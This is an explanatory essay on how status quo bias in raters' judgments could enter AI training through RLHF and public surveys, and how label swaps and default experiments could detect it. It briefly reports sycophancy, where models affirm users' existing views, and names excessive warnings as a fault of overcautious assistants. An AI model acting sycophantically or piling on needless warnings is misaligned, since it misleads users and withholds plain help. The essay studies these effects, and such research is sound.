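# Detecting status quo bias in the human judgments used to train AI

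## What status quo bias is and how it could enter AI training data

Status quo bias is a tendency to favour an option because it is the status quo, when there is no good reason to. "Status quo" can mean the current option or the option that results if nobody acts. These are usually the same, since most arrangements continue when people leave them alone, but they can differ. Economists and psychologists have found that people tend to favour the status quo when choosing investments, electricity supply and health plans. Philosophers disagree about when this is a mistake.

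Developers train and steer AI systems with human judgments: ratings of answers, choices between answers, and surveys on how an AI system should behave. If people favour some answers only because they match existing practice, a model could learn the same preference. However, most of the evidence on status quo bias comes from psychology, economics and philosophy, and does not measure the bias in AI training data.

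### From a judgment to a model's behaviour

The main route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) breaks into three stages. First, human annotators compare two of a model's answers to the same prompt and pick one. Then a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. Annotators never see most of the answers their choices shape.

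Judgments come as ratings, which score one answer alone (4 out of 5, say), or as comparisons. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, explains that almost everyone trains on comparisons and reduces each one to a chosen and a rejected answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns these into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

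When two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either one. The further A's score is above the other's, the more often raters pick A. The formula doesn't include the rater's reasons, so it treats choosing an answer because it was better the same as choosing it because it sounded like what assistants already do.

Some invented figures show how training could amplify a small bias in raters' choices. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters pick the more conventional one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits those choices scores the conventional answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In a common form of the fine-tuning objective, a parameter β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, and the best solution multiplies the starting odds between the two answers by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, that factor is about 58. A model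 that initially gave the two answers equally often would end up giving the conventional one about 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this, but it would still push the model toward the conventional answer.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) relies on the same mechanism, in which the reward model can learn a bias from annotators' preferences and fine-tuning can amplify it. The paper's closest precedent is sycophancy, the tendency of models to affirm what a user already believes. Earlier analyses of existing preference data found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. This makes it credible that biased judgments can lead to biased model behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether status quo bias has had this effect.

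Human judgments also reach models through written rules. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and uses it as a target for training and evaluation. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time, and OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) had used public input more directly. Its researchers gathered public preferences on Polis, an online deliberation platform, wrote them up as a "constitution" of principles, and fine-tuned a language model to follow it.

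Developers still use these routes. OpenAI lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for its 2026 model GPT-5.6. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human preferences may matter less as developers train more on tasks with checkable answers, but point out that preference data remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

### Three points of entry

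The rest of this discussion uses an invented example in which users of an AI assistant currently see 10 unrequested safety warnings per 100 requests for advice. The developer asks people whether that number should change.

The question is realistic. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith list "excessive warnings, disclaimers, or caveats" among the faults of an overcautious assistant. The question also has no obvious right answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that people may prefer a cautious answer in safety-critical matters and dislike it in casual conversation. The number can go up or down, and nothing about the figure 10 suggests that it is correct.

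Status quo bias can enter training data through the subject of the answers that people rate. Suppose a user asks whether AI assistants give too many warnings, and one answer defends the present rate while the other argues for halving it. A rater who leans towards existing practice picks the defence, even if the instructions don't include a description of that practice, because the rater already knows it. The same could happen with answers about voting ages or school hours. A model trained on many such choices might learn to consistently defend whatever was current when the raters made them.

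Status quo bias can also enter through the answer options. The developer might ask people to choose between 5, 10 and 15 warnings and tell them that assistants now give 10. The options can also include existing behaviour without labelling it. In OpenAI's survey, one of the four answers to each prompt came from GPT-4o, an existing model, while the other three were meant to cover different realistic opinions on how to respond. A participant who used ChatGPT every day could have recognised GPT-4o's style.

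Current practice doesn't always win when it is among the options. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people take part in three ways of dividing an AI safety budget. The researchers treated one of these as the status quo: giving input to a single AI system that reasons alone. Participants preferred having an AI agent represent them in a group discussion to using the single system, and most liked joining the discussion themselves best. This rules out an overwhelming attachment to the researchers' baseline, but not a weaker one. The alternatives might have won by more if the single system had been the new option. Testing this would require an experiment that varied which process people believed was current.

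A survey's answer options may cluster around the present for reasons unrelated to the people answering. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour 0 to 3 months ahead of the present, so that the text stays close to what models already do or soon will. This is a sensible way to write a usable document, but it means that a survey built around the Spec starts with options near current behaviour.

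The remaining point of entry is **the form**. A slider might already be set to 10 when the page opens, so a hurried participant who clicks "next" votes for 10. Here the status quo is the option recorded if the participant does nothing, which may differ from current practice. If the slider opened on 5 while assistants still gave 10 warnings, leaving it alone would be a vote for change. Subtler features matter too. Lambert remarks that "every interface shapes the preference it captures," and contrasts a five-point scale whose middle means "about the same" with an eight-point scale that forces the rater to take a side.

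### Two definitions and a telltale sign

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), a philosophy paper on human enhancement, defines status quo bias as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo." This definition makes the bias an error, so anyone who alleges it has to show that the preference is irrational.

Bostrom and Ord illustrate this difficulty with a well-known experiment. Researchers gave one group of students decorated mugs for filling in a questionnaire and gave another group large chocolate bars, then offered everyone a trade. Because the researchers assigned the gifts at random, roughly half the students should have held the one they liked less, yet about 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord do not count this as a clear case of status quo bias, because the students may have grown attached to their gifts. If so, they acted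 sensibly on a real liking, even if it had an odd origin.

They reject the same excuse for ethical judgments. Someone who evaluates a policy is supposed to reach a sound verdict, not report a personal fondness. Other people's feelings about a change do count among its consequences, but the evaluator can misjudge how strong those feelings are. This matters for AI feedback because its tasks mix the two kinds of question. A rater's attachment to 10 warnings is valid data if the developer asks which answer the rater enjoys more, but it doesn't answer the question of which rate would serve users best.

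Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses "status quo bias" neutrally, to mean a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. Whether the disposition is rational is a separate question, and Nebel argues that it sometimes is. The "because" refers to motive, so the belief that the option is current must be at least part of what causes the preference, though the person need not be aware of this. Nebel rejects the narrower definition, on which a biased person prefers the status quo *merely* because it is the status quo. Hardly anyone has only that one feature in mind, and psychologists themselves explain the bias through other motives, such as a dislike of losses.

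Nebel also suggests checking whether a preference would survive if the person learned that the option was not the status quo. For example, someone might say the assistant should keep giving 10 warnings, then learn that it actually gives 5. If they no longer support 10, Nebel would take that as good evidence that the status quo partly explained their preference. If they still want 10, the preference probably rests on something else.

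Nebel's opening example is close to a natural trial of this kind. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its classic drink with a sweeter formula that had done much better in blind tests, where tasters did not know which drink was current. Consumers who knew the classic drink was being replaced objected to losing it. The comparison is loose, since the tasters and the protesters may have been different people, and tasting a drink differs from having one withdrawn.

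If a person switches from 10 warnings to 5 after learning that the assistant gives 5, the switch is evidence of status quo bias but doesn't prove it. The person may infer that 5 has had a long trial with real users, or that the developer had data in favour of it. Switching could then be a reasonable response to new information.

### Dependence and bias

A judgment shows *status quo dependence* if making a different option the status quo would change it. *Status quo bias* is status quo dependence that no good reason supports. Bostrom and Ord's definition of status quo bias matches this second term. Nebel's is close to the first, though it concerns a person's motives as well as the pattern of their choices. An author who reports "status quo bias" may therefore be alleging an error or only describing a tendency, and it is worth checking which.

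Showing that judgments depend on the status quo takes different evidence from showing that they are biased. An experimenter can show dependence by varying which option people believe is current, or which one results from doing nothing, and checking whether their judgments change. To show bias, someone must also examine the reasons that might justify the change and show that none of them does. Experiments alone can't settle this, because whether a reason is good is partly a question about values. Bostrom and Ord believe the bias is widespread, but they still concede that "it is hard to prove irrationality or bias."

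Confusing the two could lead a developer to discard sound information. Suppose ratings of the 10-warning policy fall once people stop believing that it is current. Part of that fall might reflect the raters' sensible wariness of an untested setting, and a developer who treated the whole fall as error and subtracted it from the data would lose that information. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which proposes a way to make reward learning less sensitive to biased feedback, acknowledges a related risk of paternalism in letting a language model determine the truth despite what people explicitly said.

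### What else could explain a preference for the current option

**Loss aversion**, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, can produce status quo dependence by itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person values the extra protection of 10 warnings over 5 at 4 points, and the extra brevity of 5 warnings over 10 at 6 points. If losses and gains count equally, 5 warnings are better by 2 points. But if losses count double, the person keeps whichever number is current. Moving from 10 to 5 loses protection (−8) and gains brevity (+6), while moving from 5 to 10 gains protection (+4) and loses brevity (−12).

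Bostrom and Ord think loss aversion is a significant part of the explanation for status quo bias. The two are still distinct, because people don't always measure losses from the current state. If the developer had promised to cut the number from 10 to 5, users might experience staying at 10 as a loss, and loss aversion would push them towards change.

**Omission bias** means judging harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting, without good reason. Keeping 10 warnings normally requires no action, so a person might choose it to avoid causing an accident by removing one. If a scheduled update will cut the number to 5 unless somebody cancels it, omission bias favours 5, while attachment to the current number still favours 10. Bostrom and Ord mention a suggestion that omission bias explains some findings that researchers had attributed to status quo bias.

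**Mere familiarity** is harder to distinguish from the status quo in everyday life, because people mostly know what currently exists. The two differ for a user who spent years with an assistant that gave 3 warnings per 100 requests and switched last week to one that gives 10. That user is still more familiar with 3, even though 10 is now the status quo. Annotators who read assistant prose all day may also come to like its rhythms through familiarity, without thinking about which behaviour is current.

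Some people have good reasons for preferring current behaviour. Someone might have looked at the evidence and concluded that 10 warnings cover most of the risky requests without cluttering the harmless ones. That person would still prefer 10 if assistants currently gave 5, so their judgment doesn't depend on the status quo. Counting how many people favour the status quo is therefore nearly useless as a test for bias. The 80% agreement that OpenAI found between its participants and its existing rules could reflect a preference for familiar behaviour, or it could mean that the rules are mostly good.

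The difficult cases involve legitimate reasons that depend on the status quo. Nebel gives several examples. The United States might be better off with the metric system, yet the cost of switching could outweigh the benefit. Someone who is happy with one brand of computer may not want to risk trying another. A cyclist may take the same route every day because working out a better one isn't worth the effort. In the warnings example, the developer would have to retrain and retest the assistant to change the number of warnings, and it knows how users fare at 10 warnings but not at 5. If 5 were the current number, both would be reasons to keep 5. A person who prefers the current number for these reasons shows status quo dependence, but that alone doesn't make them biased.

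Whether such a reason is a good one depends on what the developer asked. If the question was "Should we change the number?", raters can reasonably consider the cost of changing it. But if it was "Which number would be best for users?", a rater who answers 10 because retraining is expensive has answered the first question instead. Preference data record the answer but not the reason for it.

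## Changing which option is described as current

One test for status quo dependence is a *label swap*, in which everyone chooses between the same options, but the one described as current varies at random between people. If an option gets more support when it is described as current, people's judgments depend on the status quo, at least on average, though this dependence is not necessarily a bias.

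### The 1988 experiments

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser reported the first controlled experiments of this kind. They gave 486 students, mostly first-year MBAs, a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. In one, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and chooses between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, Treasury securities and municipal bonds. In the neutral version, the uncle left cash. In the status quo versions, he left a portfolio with a significant portion already invested in one of the four options, and the student decides whether to leave it there. The student is also told that taxes and commissions on any change are insignificant, which is meant to remove the *transition cost*, the cost of moving to a new state as distinct from the merits of that state.

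A question with four options therefore had five versions, one neutral and four that each described a different option as the current one. Each student saw only one version of any question. Some questions also had versions with two or three options. One of the results below was the opposite of status quo bias.

| Option, and number of options offered | Chose it when it was current | Chose it in the neutral version | Chose it when another option was current |
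| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job at an East Coast college (2) | 80% (16 of 20) | 74% (23 of 31) | 21% (8 of 38) |
| 60% of a safety budget to cars, 40% to highways (2) | 61% (11 of 18) | 46% (11 of 24) | 24% (4 of 17) |
| 70% of the budget to cars, 30% to highways (4) | 52% (25 of 48) | 18% (5 of 28) | 16% (13 of 80) |
| Moderate-risk shares (2) | 63% (27 of 43) | 60% (15 of 25) | 44% (21 of 48) |
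| Tan car rather than white (2) | 40% (10 of 25) | 56% (14 of 25) | 52% (12 of 23) |

The groups were small, so any single row could mislead. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled all the questions and found that two simple equations summarised them:

share choosing an option when it is current = 0.17 + 0.83 × its neutral share

share choosing it when another option is current = 0.83 × its neutral share

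If half the students would pick an option in the neutral version, about 59% pick it when it is described as current, and the share picking the only other option falls to 41%. One way to read the equations is that 17% of people take whatever is current and the other 83% choose as they would have anyway. The data fit that reading but don't establish it, because nobody answered two versions of the same question.

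Labels also affected answers on a numerical scale, a format closer to a question about how many safety warnings an AI assistant should give. Students playing a water commissioner decided how much water a town should get in a drought, after reading what the previous commissioner had allocated. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous allocation was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. Raising the previous allocation by 200,000 therefore raised the average answer by about 50,000. Some of this effect could be anchoring, in which people's answers shift toward any number they have just read. A further version could present 300,000 as a figure from a rejected proposal, to test whether it affects answers as much when it isn't the status quo.

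In discussions afterwards, most students accepted that the group had favoured current options, but seemed unaware that they might have done so themselves. Many hadn't noticed the differences in wording. This suggests a developer would learn little by asking raters whether they favour existing practice.

### Did the result replicate?

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with American participants recruited online, 311 in a first round and 316 a year later. They preregistered the work, publishing their hypotheses and plans before collecting data. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had always listed the current option first, so some students might have picked it just because it was at the top. Xiao and colleagues shuffled the order and made participants correctly identify the current option before they could see the choices.

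They found support for the effect in three of the four scenarios. They measured it with Cohen's h, which expresses the gap between two percentages on a scale where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. (A rise from 45% to 70% gives an h of about 0.51.) These figures compare how often people chose an option when it was current with how often they chose it when another option was:

- In the safety budget scenario, h was at least 0.44 for every option in both rounds.
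- For the college jobs it ranged from 0.27 to 0.75.
- For the investments it ranged from 0.16 to 0.47, and some of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance.
- For the colour of a car, no option showed a significant effect in both rounds.

I would expect label swaps on AI behaviour to vary at least this much.

Xiao and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the differences between scenarios. A buyer can easily change the colour of a car by telling the dealer, and most people know which colours they like. Leaving a job brings to mind moving house and losing colleagues, even if the question mentions neither. Participants may also have assumed that other people had already examined and accepted the current safety budget. The study could not test these explanations, but some would make the shift reasonable.

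The options were also worded differently across versions of the budget question, a *confound* that could itself explain the difference in answers. The neutral version offered to "allocate 60% to auto safety and 40% to highway safety". When 70% was current, the same option was worded as decreasing auto safety funding by 10% and raising highway safety funding by a like amount. Participants had to calculate the resulting split, and "decrease" may sound unpleasant. A cleaner label swap would describe every option in the same words and change only the sentence identifying the current one.

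### Keeping the information equal

People usually know more about the current option than about its rivals, so labelling an option as current can change what they think they know about it. In *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, Maltz and Romagnoli (2015) varied how much people knew about an option separately from whether it was the status quo. The 143 students in their study chose between gambles that paid real money depending on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. Some bags held 50 chips of each colour. Others were ambiguous, meaning that the students did not know the mix of colours.

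Each student first made a series of choices with no status quo. The experimenters then created one by giving the student one of the gambles, which paid $10 or $4, and offered the same choices again as decisions to keep it or switch.

When exactly one of the two gambles was ambiguous, owning a gamble made students more likely to choose it. The increase was 12 percentage points when they owned the known gamble and 10 points when they owned the ambiguous one. The increase was 4 points when both gambles were known and 1 point when both were ambiguous, and neither was statistically significant.

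Caution about the unknown can't explain this pattern. It would have made the ambiguous gamble less attractive in the first round too, and students became more attached even to an ambiguous gamble once they owned it. Maltz and Romagnoli conjecture that people keep what they have when two options are hard to compare because they differ in kind.

Other experiments may find a clear effect even with equal information about the options. Each of the four groups here had only 31 to 43 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's investment question also gave probabilities for both kinds of shares, and people still chose moderate-risk shares more often when they were the current investment.

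A developer should therefore control what people know about each option. In the warnings example, the developer could say that both settings went through the same six-month trial and report the same kinds of results for each. It could also use four versions, one for each combination of which setting is current and which has trial data. This would show whether people favour the current setting, the tested setting, or mainly a setting that is both.

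Participants can still draw conclusions that the experimenter didn't intend. In early sessions, Maltz and Romagnoli found that many students guessed the mix of chips from the prizes on offer. The researchers solved this by letting digits from a stock market index determine the mix, and asked students afterwards whether their beliefs had changed. A developer could similarly ask participants what they assumed about each setting's safety record. Even with equal information about both settings, people may demand stronger evidence for a change than for leaving things alone.

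### Label swaps through a chatbot

Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, brought the test closer to everyday AI use by having a chatbot present the budget, investment and job decisions to 756 people. Each decision had two options. Before deciding, some people answered simple questions about their preferences, while others also did a task that required arithmetic and memory.

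Of the budget, investment and job decisions, only the budget decision showed a significant shift after either task. After the simple task, 39% chose the 60–40 split when it was current, against 10% when an equal split was current (h = 0.72). After the harder task, the figures were 54% and 17% (h = 0.80). According to the paper's abstract, two of the three simple-task scenarios agreed with earlier studies, which is a generous reading of these results.

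The estimates were slightly larger after the harder task in all three scenarios, so Pilli and Nallur suggest that mental effort may strengthen the effect. With about 40 people per version, though, differences as small as 0.72 versus 0.80 could easily be due to chance. Strong preferences may also have limited the label's effect, since about 80% of people chose the moderate-risk investment in the neutral version.

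The study shows that a label can affect choices made in a conversation with a chatbot. The participants were deciding about budgets, investments and jobs, so it doesn't show that labels affect how people rate AI answers. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) adapts the same three scenarios, again with one neutral version and two status quo versions. To try a label swap with its own raters, an AI developer would need to write questions about the behaviour they are judging.

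### A worked example with safety warnings

Suppose a developer asks 800 people whether an assistant should give few warnings (5 per 100 requests) or many (10 per 100). Half of them, chosen at random, read that the assistant currently gives few, and the other half read that it currently gives many. The question is otherwise the same, and no answer is pre-selected. The assistant is imaginary, so the developer doesn't have to mislead anyone about a real product.

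With invented results, 280 of the 400 people choose few when it is current, which is 70%. When many is current, 180 of 400 choose few, or 45%. The label shifts support by 25 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much that figure would vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.70 × 0.30/400 + 0.45 × 0.55/400) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 points

The 95% interval for the 25-point shift is about 18 to 32 points (1.96 standard errors either side), so chance is a poor explanation for it.

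The developer still needs to know what people want. Averaging the two versions gives 57.5% for few, but that figure includes people who would have chosen whichever setting was current. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, provide a way to separate them out. Each person belongs to one of four types, depending on what they would choose under each label:

| Type | Choice when few is current | Choice when many is current | Share, if nobody resists the label |
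| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always few | Few | Few | 45% |
| Always many | Many | Many | 30% |
| Follows the label | Few | Many | 25% |
| Resists the label | Many | Few | 0% |

The shares in the last column follow from assuming that nobody rejects an option because it is current. Under that assumption, the 45% who choose "few" when "many" is current would always choose "few", and the 30% who choose "many" when "few" is current would always choose "many". The remaining 25% choose whichever option is described as current.

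That leaves 75% who choose consistently, and few wins 60% of them:

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60

If the developer had decided to reduce warnings only with 60% support, the 57.5% average across the versions would block the change, even though 60% of the consistent choosers support it.

True support for "few" among all 800 people is less certain, because the label followers' choices don't show which setting they prefer. It is 45% if none of them prefers "few" and 70% if all of them do. Sampling error adds four or five points of uncertainty at each end.

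### What the calculation assumes

Goldin and Reck rely on four assumptions, which in this example amount to the following:

1. The label doesn't change which setting a person really prefers. This fails if people reasonably treat "current" as evidence that a setting is safe, or if they count the cost of switching as part of the question.
2. The two groups don't differ systematically. Random assignment takes care of this.
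3. People who would choose the same setting under both labels really prefer it. This fails if something else distorts both versions equally, such as a description that makes warnings sound more useful than they are.
4. Nobody resists the label. This fails if some people are so annoyed with current assistants that they reject whatever setting the question calls current.

The estimates depend heavily on the fourth assumption. If 10% of people resist the label, the same survey results would mean that 35% always choose few, 20% always choose many and 35% follow the label. The shift would still be 25 points, because it equals the percentage of followers minus the percentage of resisters. But about 64% of the consistent choosers would choose few.

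With no limit on the number of resisters, at least 60% of the consistent choosers choose "few", provided there are any consistent choosers. But support for "few" in the whole population could be anywhere from 15% to 100%. A developer can partly check the assumption by looking at subgroups. If daily users chose "few" less often when it was described as current, at least some of them must have been resisting the label.

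It would also be risky to assume that the label followers split 60–40 like everyone else. In the 2018 working paper version, Goldin and Reck applied their method to a firm that stopped asking new employees to sign up for a pension plan and began enrolling them automatically. Enrolment was 49% under the first policy and 86% under the second. Under the four assumptions, 63% of employees chose consistently, and 78% of those preferred to enrol. But groups with more consistent choosers also tended to have more people who wanted the pension. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71% of the inconsistent employees preferred to enrol. That adjustment assumes that consistency is unrelated to preference among people who are alike in those respects.

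Some people may have no settled preference about warnings. If that is true of the label followers, the survey has no preference to recover from them, and the 60% figure among the consistent choosers may be the most useful result it can provide.

### Asking one person both versions

Random assignment shows the average effect of the label, but not which people it affected. If the label pushed nobody away from the option it described as current, then of the 280 people who chose "few" when it was current, about 180 would have chosen it anyway and about 100 chose it because of the label. Both groups gave the same recorded answer, so the developer can't identify and remove the 100, or tell whether any particular rater is biased.

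Asking each person both versions could reveal individual differences. It could also detect people who resist the label, which would test the fourth assumption directly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that experiments showing each person only one version can't accurately measure how common framing effects on moral judgments are. A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by wording that leaves the described facts unchanged. A label swap does change one fact, which option is current, but the same measurement problem applies.

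The drawback is that people may notice what the experimenter is doing. *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within‐Subject Designs* (Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, 2018) describes a long-standing assumption that participants who discover the purpose of such a test will make their answers match. Someone who chose "few" in the first version might choose it again just to look consistent.

In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) found that people who enjoy thinking hard were more consistent than others when they saw both versions of a problem, but just as susceptible to its wording when they saw only one. A rater who gives matching answers to both versions may therefore still be influenced by which option is labeled current in ordinary work, where only one version appears.

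An earlier answer can also influence a later one even when people have no wish to look consistent. In another part of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's study, students leased aircraft for an airline two years in a row, with no cost for changing the fleet. Among students given a bad economic forecast in the first year, 43% chose a large fleet. Another group got a good forecast first and the bad one in the second year, when 57% chose a large fleet. The groups had only 23 and 28 students, so this is weak evidence that people tend to stay with their own earlier choices.

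Experimenters can make the comparison less obvious. Maltz and Romagnoli mixed in unrelated choices and put a separate task between the two rounds. Lawson, Larrick and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of how obvious the comparison is in an experiment with 1,846 people. Some participants saw both versions of a problem side by side, while others saw them in separate sessions at least 24 hours apart.

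A developer could combine the two approaches by giving everyone one randomly chosen version first and the other version days later, about a different imaginary assistant. The first answers alone would give an estimate of the average shift, unaffected by the second version. Another group should answer the same version twice, because people sometimes change their minds for no particular reason. If 10% of that group switched, and 35% switched when the label changed, the label would probably account for much of the difference. A single switch still wouldn't show whether that person had followed the label or just changed their mind.

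## Changing the default, the need to act, and the wording

Except in a label swap, the current option usually differs from the alternatives in more than its label. It will continue if nobody acts, a survey may preselect it, and the survey's author will probably describe the alternatives by what people would gain or lose compared with it. If people favour the current option, any of these differences could be the reason.

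Experimenters can separately change which answer is pre-selected, which outcome follows if the decision-maker does nothing, and whether the text presents the same outcome as a gain or a loss. The word "default" covers both the pre-selected answer and the result of inaction because they go together in many real policies. For example, a driver who ignores an insurance form gets whichever policy was already ticked. A survey can have one without the other. Leaving a box ticked on a questionnaire about AI assistants' warnings doesn't change any assistant, and a question can describe an update that will happen unless someone stops it, even if no answer is pre-selected.

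### Car insurance in two states

New Jersey from 1988 and Pennsylvania from 1990 let drivers choose between a cheaper car insurance policy that restricted the right to sue after an accident and a more expensive one that kept the full right. The cheaper policy was the default in New Jersey, and the more expensive one was the default in Pennsylvania. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, used these markets to illustrate how framing affects real purchases. In the figures that Xiao and colleagues take from that work, about 20% of New Jersey drivers bought the full right to sue, and 75% of Pennsylvania drivers kept it.

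Nobody assigned drivers to states at random, so differences in premiums, courts or the drivers themselves may account for part of the 55-point gap. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes a hypothetical version that removes most of those differences. The study offered one group of people the New Jersey plan and another the Pennsylvania plan. In the New Jersey group, 23% chose the full right to sue, compared with 53% in the Pennsylvania group. That 30-point gap is smaller but still large. Real drivers also had to do paperwork, which some may never have read, and this could explain part of the remaining difference.

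### How large are default effects?

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who took it by about 27 percentage points. Results varied a great deal. The effect was statistically significant in the expected direction in 46 datasets, not significant in 10, and significant in the opposite direction in 2.

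Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, which can inflate an average. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it, though they caution that such checks are unreliable when results vary so much. The dispute is sharper over nudges in general, which include defaults and things like portion sizes in cafeterias. A 2022 meta-analysis put the average effect of a nudge at 0.43 standard deviations, but two teams that corrected for unpublished results got an average of about zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) replies that the corrected averages hide a wide spread of effects, and estimates that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repeat. On either view, 27 points is a poor forecast for any particular form, so a developer would have to test defaults on the form it uses.

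It also helps to include a version with no default. In a well-known experiment from 2003, people imagined moving to a new state and saying whether they wanted to be organ donors. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, gives the results: 82% agreed when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Someone who saw only the 82% and the 42% might assume that each default had pulled people its way. In fact, nearly all of the difference came from the default against donating. (The calculation of consistent choosers also works here, with the default in place of the label.)

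Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the organ donation question with 1,920 Americans in all and again found that the default mattered. They then showed participants a form that read either "Notify me about more health surveys" or "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", with yes, no or neither pre-selected. Chandrashekar and colleagues found no evidence that the pre-selected answer mattered, but more people signed up under the positive wording. For this question, the original study had found a default effect and no significant effect of wording. A quick question at the end of an online survey is more like an AI rating task than organ donation is, so this failure to replicate is a reason not to assume that pre-selected answers have large effects on ratings.

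### Why people stay with a default

One explanation is the *effort* of switching. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. Some people who would have ticked the box presumably won't visit a notary. Changing a survey answer takes one click, so effort should matter less there, although it may matter more to a rater with 300 comparisons to finish. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders judge how hard it was to switch in each study and found no link with the size of the effect, but few of the studies had varied the difficulty much.

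People may also take a default as an *implied recommendation*. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* repeated three 2006 experiments on this idea with 602 participants, and all three replicated successfully. Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024), in *Framing the Default*, describe a shopping experiment that points the same way. Shoppers were more likely to reject the default product when they learned that the seller was in financial trouble and might go out of business, apparently because they stopped trusting the seller's implied recommendation.

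Following a trusted recommendation can be sensible, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to learn what people think. If the developer preselects 10 because it seems about right, and participants keep that answer because they assume the developer knows best, the survey records the developer's own guess.

Giuliani, Cannito and colleagues (2022), in *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior*, asked people why they thought an option had been pre-selected. About half said a calculation had shown it to be the most rational choice, and the default had a clear effect in this group. About a quarter said experts had chosen it, and the effect wasn't significant among them. This second group was much smaller, so its result is only weak evidence against the idea that people defer to authority. Participants also answered after making their choices, so some who had kept the default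 may have called it rational to justify themselves.

If *inattention* explains the effect of defaults, they should matter most when people are rushed. Four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* fit this prediction. Defaults in favour of an action had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial one or none when they had longer. But hurried people may also rely more on any recommendation they see in a default, so time pressure alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

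The explanation closest to status quo bias is attachment. People may treat the pre-selected option as something they already have and experience switching as a loss. Kahneman and colleagues report an experiment with 77 students in which some received a mug and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Others, who had no mug, chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with cash, but the typical owner wanted at least $7.12 for the mug, while the typical chooser preferred the cash from $3.12.

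People's attachment to what they have may affect their choices but not their ratings. In another experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, half of a class of 63 students received pens and the rest received a token for an unspecified gift. When everyone later chose between a pen and two chocolate bars, 56% of the pen owners took the pen, compared with 24% of the others. Yet when the students ranked six possible gifts by attractiveness, the owners didn't rate pens any higher. Owning a pen seems to have made students reluctant to give it up without making them think it was a better object. If AI raters behave similarly, a developer who asks them how good each warning setting is could miss an attachment that would appear if they were asked whether to give one up.

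Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects in studies whose defaults seemed to convey a recommendation or to represent the status quo. This is only modest support for either explanation, because the coders were guessing what participants had thought, and the link with the status quo was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis.

### Acting to keep things the same

A person who always avoids acting usually makes the same choices as a person who is attached to the current state. In *Status-quo and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron (1992) distinguished the two with stories in which a change will happen unless someone objects.

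In one story, Frank's investment manager asks whether he would object to switching his shares from Company B to Company A. Frank doesn't object, and ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had kept them. Henry is asked a similar question about his own shares. He objects and keeps them, and ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had let them be switched. Frank's holdings changed because he did nothing, while Henry acted to keep his the same. Twenty people ranked how bad the characters would feel in this story and in four others, about a flight, a course, a job and a taxi ride. In all five stories, they expected, on average, that the person who had acted would feel worse. People seem to expect to regret a bad outcome more if they acted, even when they acted to prevent a change.

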